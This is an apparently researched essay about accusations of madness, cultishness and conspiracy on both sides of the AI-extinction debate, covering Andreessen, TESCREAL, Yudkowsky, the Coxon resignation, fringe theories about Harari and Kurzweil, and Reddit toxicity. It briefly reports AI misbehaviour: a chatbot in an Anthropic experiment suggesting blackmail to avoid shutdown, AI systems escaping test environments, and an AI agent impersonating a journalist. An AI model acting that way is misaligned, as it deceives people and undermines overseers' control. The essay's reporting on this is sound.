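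Andreessen went further that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which contains what Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called a literal enemies list of "bad ideas". One of them was "existential risk". The manifesto aims at ideas and not people, but the distinction is hard to maintain alongside another passage, quoted by Fortune (2023), which says that slowing AI will cost lives and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder". The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who calls himself a techno-optimist too, objected to "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy" in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*

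The argument that delaying AI is murder counts the lives a delay would lose but not the lives it might save. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. But there are about 8 billion people, so the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Accelerationists can reasonably doubt that it would, but calling one side murderers doesn't help to estimate the probabilities.

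If having a creed, saints and a promised future makes a group a cult, the label fits the manifesto's side as well as the people who warn of catastrophe. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* called the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress" and counted 113 uses of "we believe". The first of the manifesto's patron saints is Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of a founder of effective accelerationism, which describes itself as a "meta-religion".

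### TESCREAL

A more scholarly accusation comes from the left. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's present harms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, argue that seven movements form a single ideology. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s
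- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world
- cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through the universe
- rationalism, meaning the community just mentioned
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to produce better humans. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of doom both feed the race to build an all-purpose AI, because both make it seem like the most important thing in history. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers should build systems with defined uses because they can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

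Some of this history is accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. The funding also overlaps, since two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. But where an idea came from doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

The TESCREAL label also covers people who can't stand one another. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, is the source of much of the cosmism in the acronym. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) calls effective altruists' beliefs "unpleasantly weird" and accuses the movement of manipulating the media. Andreessen cheerfully put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but the label also covers the people he calls a cult for warning of AI catastrophe.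 A shared ideology can't explain why he and they disagree about that danger.

If ideology drove the fear, optimists and pessimists should differ mainly in their values. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They had several language models break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They then compared pairs from opposite sides and looked for premises that could not both be true.

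The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, the AI scientist who thinks the risk is effectively zero, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions.

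This counts against the idea that a strange morality separates the worriers from everyone else. However, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, more than for any other type, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues also analysed the reasons people gave, which may not be why they hold their views. They mention an earlier project in which experts from both camps worked together for months and barely converged, so if failing to be persuaded is a sign of fanaticism, the optimists show it as well.

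### Airstrikes and the Antichrist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, is usually cited as an example of an existential-risk thinker who endorses violence because of an article he wrote for *Time* in March 2023. There he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track all the chips sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved.

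In the part that people remember, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

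Critics turned Yudkowsky's proposal into a call to bomb data centres. Some turned it into a call for nuclear strikes, though he had not proposed a nuclear first strike. Andreessen wrote in his essay that the believers were already calling for physical violence. Yudkowsky replied that he had proposed a treaty, which states would enforce as they enforce other laws. He said he opposed violence by individuals because it would be wrong and would not work.

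That reply is correct about who would use force, which matters a great deal, but bombing a country that never signed the treaty would still be an act of war. Accepting a higher risk of nuclear war also means putting hundreds of millions of lives at risk. Yudkowsky thinks this is justified because he believes the alternative is almost certain death for everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should find the same policy appalling. Most existential-risk thinkers never propose anything like it, but his published proposal gives people a basis for suspecting that such thinkers would sacrifice some people to save many.

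The accusation has since spread to the whole movement. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, but one case is too little evidence to show whether warnings inspire attacks. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it received a request to comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism" from a journalist who did not exist. It cites the publication Model Republic, which concluded that the "journalist" was an AI agent.

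Peter Thiel objects on theological grounds. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. He said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been a Dr Strangelove, a scientist doing evil science, but that today it would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. His underlying worry is that a tyrant could take over the world by promising to protect people from catastrophe.

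This reverses the old stereotype by making the villain the person who wants to stop the experiment. It contains a serious point, because a worldwide ban on large training runs would require somebody to hold unusually strong international authority. But it misdescribes Yudkowsky, a transhumanist who wants to stop one line of research and hopes technology will greatly extend human life. Thiel, an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, used to know this well.

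### A sales pitch?

While Thiel thinks the warnings serve a future tyrant, other critics think they serve AI companies. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that they advertise the product as extraordinarily powerful. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed.

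The dates are evidence against Ball's version. I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves beyond human intelligence in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The companies adopted the story, and some founders started their companies because of it.

Serazio's version is about effects, which are hard to measure. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the increase in funding and the worry. However, they did not test the claim themselves, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

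Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured worry, however, and politicians and regulators might still be distracted because their time is limited.

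Some of the industry is also spending money to discredit the warnings, which companies would be unlikely to do if the warnings were their own advertising. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

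The same committees also raise a narrower suspicion, that the regulation doomers want would favour Anthropic, which has long sold itself as the responsible company. That could be true even if the warnings are bad for the industry as a whole. Anthropic has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The best test is whether it supports rules that would put it at a disadvantage.

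### Why would anyone build it?

The hype charge appeals to people partly because it would explain why AI's builders carry on while warning that it might kill everyone. If they really believed the warning, the reasoning goes, they would stop, so they must be lying or mad. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) asks why OpenAI and Anthropic "don't hit the brakes on their own" if they are so upset.

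The builders' main reason for continuing is competition. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. To take invented numbers, suppose a company believes the chance of extinction is 10% if it builds superintelligence first and 15% if a careless rival does. It would then expect quitting to make everyone less safe, so it would continue even though it thinks its own work might kill everyone. If slowing down together would reduce the risk to 2%, every company would prefer that, but none could bring it about alone.

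So building something one fears is not insane. The weak point in the argument is the 10% figure. Each company has to believe that it is more careful than whoever would replace it, and they can't all be right. Joining the race also speeds it up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to develop AI more safely, and the Associated Press now describes the two companies as locked in steep competition.

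Anyone who uses the race argument is also committed to supporting rules for everybody, because binding rules are the way out of the race. Some people at the companies have accepted this, including the employees who signed the July letter on pacing research. That commitment is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's backing for political committees that want to minimize restrictions on the industry.

A second reason is the expected benefit. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery for the chance of a cure. Critics answer that the patient gets to decide. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

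The third reason is influence. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, advised people for years to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within, which he concedes "isn't a stupid idea". Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more credible because he runs the relevant team. But insiders also help build the AI. Coxon, by his own account, spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. Pay, shares and friendships also make it easier for insiders to believe that they do more good by staying.

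These people may also just be behaving like everyone else. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. An engineer who builds AI has far more responsibility than someone who asks it to write an email, but both carry on working with AI while believing it may destroy humanity.

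### How people take the warnings

Field surveyed AI experts about these arguments, though only 111 of the 1,090 people he emailed took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people control, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other group expects AI to behave like an agent that develops drives of its own.

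Safety researchers and academics differed sharply on the idea of switching AI off, averaging 1.29 and 2.93 respectively on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought those risks were overstated. Many experts apparently think the danger is exaggerated but still worth some attention, which suggests they don't dismiss the warnings as cultish.

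The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the theory behind it. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the concepts. That may help, but familiarity could be a result of worry as much as a cause, because people read up on what frightens them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of lacking relevant knowledge.

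Ordinary people do seem to take the risk of AI catastrophe more seriously after hearing the case for it. In early 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more public awareness of these dangers, gave 500 American and Dutch people an article or a video about the risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the group's *Paper Summary*. Videos worked better than articles. Participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, so the source of the message probably matters.

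The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the material and how much from being asked the same question twice. Participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The Observatory didn't check whether the effect lasted.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. They offer three explanations: people push away reminders of death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic; and they engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which a machine takeover is not.

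The first explanation applies to the charge of madness. If most people protect themselves from thoughts of death by dismissing them, someone who talks about extinction every day will seem abnormal whether or not the argument is sound. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the AI safety community really are unusual because they can think about extinction and still function. That suggestion is speculative, and the lead researchers work for a campaign communications group, but their result was inconvenient for a movement that had spent years warning about extinction.

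Alarm attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the gathering in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a darker detail in Anthropic's paper, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and got 10 million views. Campaigners who do this will reach more people but also give critics a reason to call them hysterical.

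### Why Jacob Coxon's warning spread

On 8 September 2026, ten months after Trippenbach and colleagues advised against leading with extinction, Coxon posted seven messages announcing his resignation from Anthropic and warning of extinction. His warning reached more people than any earlier warning about extinction, with Associated Press reporting an audience of more than 100 million overnight. Five days later, paddo (2026) put the total at 169 million views in *I Agree With Jacob*.

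More senior people had said much the same with far less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over a safety culture that had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the world was in peril, got about 1 million in two days. The argument was hardly new, so its quality can't explain such a large difference.

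The support Coxon received from colleagues was new. Hubinger backed the central claim within a day, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". paddo quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A former employee is difficult to dismiss as a crank when the chief executive mostly agrees. Politicians in both parties also responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development.

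The public mood had also changed. Lichtenberg points out that when Hinton left Google in 2023, AI mostly astonished people. Opinion on data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI, turned negative in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Rogue AI had already become front-page news that summer, after AI systems escaped from test environments.

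This fits the mobilisation study better than it first appears. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people care about AI because they see it as part of a system that is making their lives harder. A warning about extinction spread most widely after AI had become a grievance about bills and neighbourhoods. The 169 million views also measure only attention and don't show whether people acted.

Luck may also explain much of the size of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A small accident at the start, such as which large account shares a post first, can decide whether this happens. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

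Some critics think the spread was planned. Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-time believer before he joined the companies, and says he chose when to go public with help from the effective altruist network. The evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college of "political technology" and a 2022 scholarship from a longtermist funder, though Goertzel admits that the exact amount of the scholarship is online gossip. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation.

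If the anonymous sources are right, that denial was misleading and it's fair to criticize it. A publicist can book many television interviews but can't easily produce 100 million views overnight. Someone who was already worried can still be sincere, and Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". But the earlier worry does weaken one popular version of the story, in which a neutral engineer saw something terrible inside Anthropic and fled.

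In Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon responded to the charge of hype by saying that he would not profit from it because he had left Anthropic before his shares vested. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, made the more useful criticism that Coxon's warning did not tell people what to do.

### Is the warning still fringe?

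When a reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's article in March 2023, people in the briefing room laughed. Three and a half years later, senators from both ends of the political spectrum were repeating the warning. President Trump still said he had no concerns about AI, so the warning has hardly become official doctrine. But half of American adults, a Nobel laureate and the head of alignment science at a leading company share the belief, so it is not fringe in the sense of being rare.

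The Philadelphia Inquirer seems to disagree, reporting that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But an expert can reject the idea that the danger is imminent and still give extinction a 5% chance in the long run, as the typical researcher in the 2023 survey did.

Much of the argument over who is mad comes from treating three claims as one. The first, that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, now has wide support among experts and the public. Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and a small minority of researchers make the second claim, that extinction is nearly certain unless everyone stops developing AI. Fewer still make the third, that preventing a training run is worth risking nuclear war. Critics tend to quote the third claim and then dismiss people who have made only the first.

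## What does fringe online commentary say, and how common is it?

The most extreme charge against the people behind AI is that they secretly want humanity to be replaced, reduced in number or ruled. This charge appears mainly in fringe commentary, meaning posts, comments and videos outside established media that make claims few people believe or no reliable evidence supports. Its usual targets are futurists, billionaires and conference speakers. Ordinary AI scientists seem to attract much less of it.

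### One plot, many versions

The American broadcaster Alex Jones was accusing technologists of plotting against humanity years before ChatGPT. *Transhumanism Has a Conspiracy Theory Problem*, a column Istvan wrote around the time of the 2014 film *Transcendence*, describes Jones's reaction to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil wanted to defeat death and bring about human-level AI, and executives and celebrities admired him. Jones took this as evidence that a rising elite meant to enslave humanity under a global government. In a rant that Istvan quotes, Jones blamed modern technology on "eugenicists" and spoke of "phasing out humanity". He said the proof could be found in public meetings and technology conferences.

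As a transhumanist, Istvan has an interest in making opponents look silly, but he identifies the belief that connects most of these stories. This is the New World Order, in which a tiny elite plans to control, enslave or eliminate everyone else. Believers easily fit transhumanism into it. When told that a brain implant could restore an Alzheimer's patient's memory, they reply that it could also track the patient.

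Since 2020 the plot has centred on the World Economic Forum, which brings politicians, executives and academics together every year in Davos, Switzerland. In June 2020 the Forum announced the Great Reset, a vaguely worded initiative for rebuilding the economy after the pandemic. Conspiracy theorists decided that the Forum and its founder, Klaus Schwab, had created the pandemic to rule or depopulate the world. Forchtner (2021), in *What Is the "Great Reset"?*, describes far-right groups using the theory to bring together their whole political agenda. *Conspiracy theory, anti-globalism, and the Freedom Convoy*, which examines far-right posts on 4chan and elsewhere, shows people using the theory to discredit the national authorities during Canada's protests against vaccine mandates.

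In the religious version, the plotters serve Satan. Thomas Horn, an evangelical writer and filmmaker, claimed that genetic engineering would recreate the Nephilim, whom he took to be the offspring of fallen angels and human women in the Book of Genesis. Istvan mentions a radio interview with Horn titled "Satan's New Lie: Transhumanism". The connection has some basis, because the serpent in Genesis tempts Eve with the promise that people will be like gods, and many transhumanists do hope to end ageing and redesign the body. A reader who sees that hope as the serpent's promise can believe in a conspiracy without documents, because they already believe the devil is behind it. Peter Thiel's lectures, by contrast, used the same imagery against people who want to stop technology.

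One version holds that the leaders are not human. In a video about Schwab, the comedian JP Sears presented the historian Yuval Noah Harari as a "reptile", according to Logically Facts' *False* (2022). Sears may only have meant it as an insult, but some people literally believe that reptilian creatures rule the world. *UFO, universe, reptilians and creatures communities on Brazilian Telegram* (2024) counted 1,159 invitations linking communities about reptilians and other creatures with communities about the New World Order.

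Some conspiracy believers object to who develops a technology rather than to the technology itself. In *Fear of a transhumanist future*, Cohen (2025) studied a loose community of conspiracy believers, many of whom welcome human augmentation, brain-computer interfaces, altered DNA and even AI if the technology comes from extraterrestrials. When humans develop something similar, the same community treats it as evidence of a global tyranny. Cohen argues that they treat dangers that might arise one day as if they were already here. Their distrust of human developers resembles Spencer Weart's explanation that fears of scientists are often really about who makes the decisions.

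Some of the stories also repeat older prejudices. The Skeptic traces certain theories about transhumanism to antisemitic sources and argues that they have reached gender-critical and radical feminist communities in a form that hides their origins. It adds that belonging to one of those communities does not make anyone an antisemite or a conspiracy theorist.

### Yuval Noah Harari and the "useless people"

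Harari has probably faced more of this than any other writer on AI. He is an Israeli historian whose book *Homo Deus* speculates about where technology may take humanity, and he spends much of his time warning against the powers he is accused of wanting. The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) listed him as a fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he returned to Davos that year.

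One much-used clip comes from Harari's March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman asked about the social consequences if machines made people economically unnecessary. Harari said he had no solution, and that the biggest question of the coming decades might be what to do with "all these useless people". He expected plenty of food but a shortage of meaning. His guess, which he called a wild one, was that most people would turn to "a combination of drugs and computer games". He thought this was already happening.

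In November 2023 the clip appeared on Instagram with a new introduction, in which a man falsely described Harari as the lead adviser to the World Economic Forum and told viewers, "They're telling you what they're planning". Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum' Revealing*, compared the clip with the full conversation. The clip included Harari's remarks about worthless people and drugs, and the words "my best guess", but left out his statements that he had no solution and that this was "just a wild guess". The editing and the introduction made his worry about the future look like a policy. The recording was eight years old and came from a nonprofit called Edge, and the Forum had nothing to do with it.

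The words were genuine, which makes a clip like this harder to dismiss than an invented quotation, and they do sound cold. Harari put the point more carefully in his 2020 Davos speech, which the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020). He said that members of a "useless class" would be useless to the economic and political system, but not to their friends and family. He was afraid for them, and said that it is much worse to be irrelevant than exploited.

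Another viral image used Harari's statement that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". The Journal traced the quotation to a TED podcast interview. In the mid-twentieth century, he said there, Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers to build the futures they wanted, whereas the future now depends on technologies to which most people contribute little except their data. Minutes later he called such scenarios "dystopian" and suggested paying people to raise children and build communities. One Facebook user nevertheless wrote that Harari was "devoted to slaying future generations".

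Much of the confusion comes from the word "we". In his 2018 Davos speech, Harari used it to mean humanity, which is learning how to predict and influence people. Logically Facts explains that Sears's editing made it sound as if "we" meant the Forum or a global elite, and as if Harari was confessing. He was arguing for regulating who owns data, so that a tiny elite would not control the future of life. In the 2020 speech he called humans "hackable animals", which also sounds like a confession. He meant that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could understand and manipulate other people. He told the rich and powerful in his audience that they would be the most closely watched under total surveillance.

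Fringe commentary also distorts figures of speech. Harari once compared AI with aliens to explain how hard it might be to contain. Lead Stories' *Klaus Schwab's 'Right Hand' Did NOT Say Aliens From WEF's Laboratories Will* (2023) fact-checks a TikTok video that presented this comparison as an announcement that aliens created in the Forum's laboratories would rule the world.

In 2023 Harari remarked that AI could write a new Bible and that there might soon be "religions that are actually correct". The website Slay News reported that the World Economic Forum wanted AI to rewrite the Bible and create correct religions. PolitiFact rated this false and gave the full passage, in which Harari first said that every religion claims its holy book came from a superhuman intelligence. His point, apparently half a joke, was that this claim would be true of a religion whose book was written by AI.

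Nearly all these stories give Harari a false job title at the Forum, which makes one professor's speculation look like an institution's programme. AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* reports that he holds no leadership position there and that, when Reuters asked about his biography on the Forum's website, a spokesperson said it "simply means he attended one of our events".

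### Invented words and one busy publisher

Other stories are not based on a real quotation. In July 2023 The People's Voice claimed in a headline that a "top WEF official", meaning Harari, had called for the elimination of dangerous conspiracy theorists. Kirmani found no such statement in the article. Full Fact's *World Economic Forum founder did not write book about ‘organised epidemics’* (2021) examined a passage, supposedly from Schwab's book on the Great Reset, about eliminating four billion "useless eaters" by 2050 through wars, epidemics and starvation. The passage comes from a 1992 conspiracy text, whose author seems to have wrongly credited it to H. G. Wells. People who have seen this passage may think Harari's phrase "useless people" echoes it, although he used the phrase more than two decades later and in a different sense.

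Several of the stories come from one source. In October 2022 the website NewsPunch presented a conversation between Harari and the Indian guru Sadhguru as a leaked video about depopulating the planet. Lead Stories' *'Evil WEF Leader' Was NOT Caught Planning 'Mass Extinction Event'* (2022) rejects that claim. NewsPunch also claimed that the Forum had declared Jesus "fake news". Haag and Ross traced that to a muddled use of *Homo Deus* and noted that one of NewsPunch's founders hosts a channel called The People's Voice. The People's Voice later published "WEF document confirms 6 billion humans will die in 2025". PolitiFact found no such document, and the deaths did not happen. Someone who saw these stories on different platforms might well think that several independent sources had exposed the Forum.

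Harari is still open to criticism. He told people to get used to being hackable animals as if this were settled, but predicting what someone will watch or buy is far from understanding them better than they understand themselves. His claim that most people contribute almost nothing to advanced technology leaves out those who mine the metals, run the power stations and teach the engineers. He also openly defends globalism, by which he means shared rules like those that make a football World Cup possible, not a world government. A nationalist can reject this kind of globalism without believing in a plot.

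Suspicion of powerful people is sometimes correct. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that some conspiracy theories describe the world accurately, even though most research treats them as irrational by definition. A fairly simple way to check an accusation against a public speaker like Harari is to read the whole passage it is based on. The accusation of a depopulation plot fails this check, although objections to his view of human nature survive it.

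### Ray Kurzweil and the date of immortality

Kurzweil's case is different because respectable outlets exaggerated his views too. At a conference in 2013, he predicted that medicine would reach a tipping point "probably" in less than 15 years, after which it would add "more time than has gone by". A person with 20 years left to live would then still have at least 20 left a year later. This would not be immortality, because people would still die in accidents and the effect would last only as long as medicine kept improving fast enough.

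The headline of 9to5Google's *Technology will enable us to be immortal within 20 years* attributed the stronger claim to him and called him "Google's head engineer", though he was an engineering director. A decade later a YouTuber revived some of his old remarks, and news sites reported them again. NDTV's *Ex Google Engineer Claims Immortality Is Attainable By 2030* reported that he expected immortality within seven years, with the help of tiny robots. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* gives his more recent forecast of a tipping point around 2032 and notes that many scientists don't believe it.

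Kurzweil can fairly be criticised for what he actually said. The date he thought probable was fifteen years from 2013, or 2028, and it has since slipped by about four years. His method is also questionable. According to Fortune, he likes to cite the Human Genome Project, which had finished only 1% of its work after seven years. Because progress was doubling every year, seven more doublings were enough to complete it (1% doubled seven times is 128%). The arithmetic is right, but reading DNA is a task that machines can repeat faster and faster. Nobody has shown that this is true of keeping a 90-year-old alive, and Kurzweil has to assume that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology".

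Kurzweil also predicts that around 2045 technology will advance too fast for "strictly biological" humans to comprehend, a moment he calls the Singularity. It is reasonable to ask what would happen to people who could not afford to merge with machines, or did not want to. Jones went much further and alleged a plan to get rid of them, but nothing Kurzweil is quoted as saying supports that.

Istvan concedes that conspiracy theorists have a couple of valid points about the technology, since some implants can be tracked and the best robotic heart then cost $200,000. He replies that prices fall and that transhumanists do not want to be tracked either, which is more a hope about the future than an answer. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* makes a deeper criticism, which concerns publicly held ideas and does not depend on a secret plan. The philosopher Max More, a leading transhumanist,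 defines the movement partly as the study of both the promises and the dangers of enhancement. The book objects that this definition plays down the movement's faith in a good outcome, since anyone who concluded that the dangers were greater would contradict transhumanism itself.

### How many people believe it?

The NewsPunch video about Jesus had 758,000 views on Rumble when Haag and Ross checked it. Kirmani reported that a post on X linking to the invented call to eliminate conspiracy theorists had 123,800 views and more than 1,000 reposts. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction drew more than 200 times as many views as the video. View counts don't measure how many people believe a claim, and fact-checkers choose stories that are already spreading, so the posts they check aren't a representative sample of what people post.

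One study found that mentions of reptilians and similar creatures on Brazilian Telegram rose from about 1,000 to 10,000 between 2020 and 2021. The study reports this as 1,000% growth, but a tenfold rise is a 900% increase. Even 10,000 mentions is small next to the nearly 1.3 million posts that the same researchers collected from communities about UFOs and the universe. The researchers studied communities where such beliefs are common, so the numbers cannot be applied to Brazilians in general.

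*Vaccine Discourse on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) followed the topics that vaccine-hesitant users discussed, including the claim that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had planned the pandemic and wanted to implant microchips in people. That topic peaked in early April 2020 and then lost importance. The study is one of the few to track a rumour about a technology leader over time, but it concerns vaccines, not AI. Nobody appears to have counted accusations against the leaders of AI companies in the comments on YouTube, X or TikTok.

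Lantian and Rose (2024), in the survey study *No Evidence That Belief in Conspiracy Theories is Negatively Related to Attitudes*, expected people who believe in conspiracies to dislike transhumanism, because conspiracy theories so often refer to a transhumanist agenda among elites. They found no sign of this. A study can miss a relationship because it is too small, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any relationship is too weak to matter, and it supported the same conclusion. The hostility of Jones and Horn may therefore not be typical of people who believe in conspiracies. One possible reason is that some believers like the technology, as Cohen's do when aliens supply it.

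*Suspicious of AI?* examined the belief that AI, or the authorities using it, will oppress humanity, in four studies with 1,897 people. In two of the experiments, participants endorsed such beliefs more strongly when the researchers presented AI as more autonomous and less interdependent with people. This suggests that suspicion comes partly from how people picture AI, not only from what they think of its makers. The category is rather broad, however, and someone who has read Geoffrey Hinton and fears that AI will take control could endorse part of it without imagining a conspiracy.

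Some people who profess bizarre beliefs in polls are also joking. *Do you really believe that?* (Williams, Marques and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 810 New Zealanders and included a farcical conspiracy theory to catch people who were not answering seriously. Respondents who said they believed it, or who admitted when asked that they had answered insincerely, endorsed substantially more conspiracy theories than the rest and were much more likely to endorse theories that contradict each other. The check is imperfect, because someone might sincerely believe the farcical theory. But a poll that found a few per cent of the public believing in reptilian leaders might reflect joking as much as belief.

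### Hostility on Reddit

Ordinary rudeness is easier to count than belief in secret plots. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of such rudeness, covers 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and mid-June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, support or argue about AI. The other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general.

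Zhang and colleagues called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would likely make someone leave a discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI system or company counted only if it was insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, settled their disagreements by discussion, and classed 112 of the posts as toxic. The team then tested ten automated detectors against these labels and chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to label the remaining posts.

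The detector caught 88 of the 112 posts that the researchers judged toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 others. So about 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic, and it missed about 21% of the toxic posts. It often missed sarcasm and sometimes flagged swearing at a product as abuse. In the communities devoted to the conflict, missed posts and false flags nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate there is more reliable than the label on any single post.

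The detector flagged 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The last column below shows each toxicity rate multiplied by the share of toxic posts aimed at the main target.

| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic | Main target of the toxic posts | Attacks on that target, as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support or use AI (46.5%) | 13.5% |
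| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) | 23.9% |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides (39.0% and 41.2%) | about 10% each |
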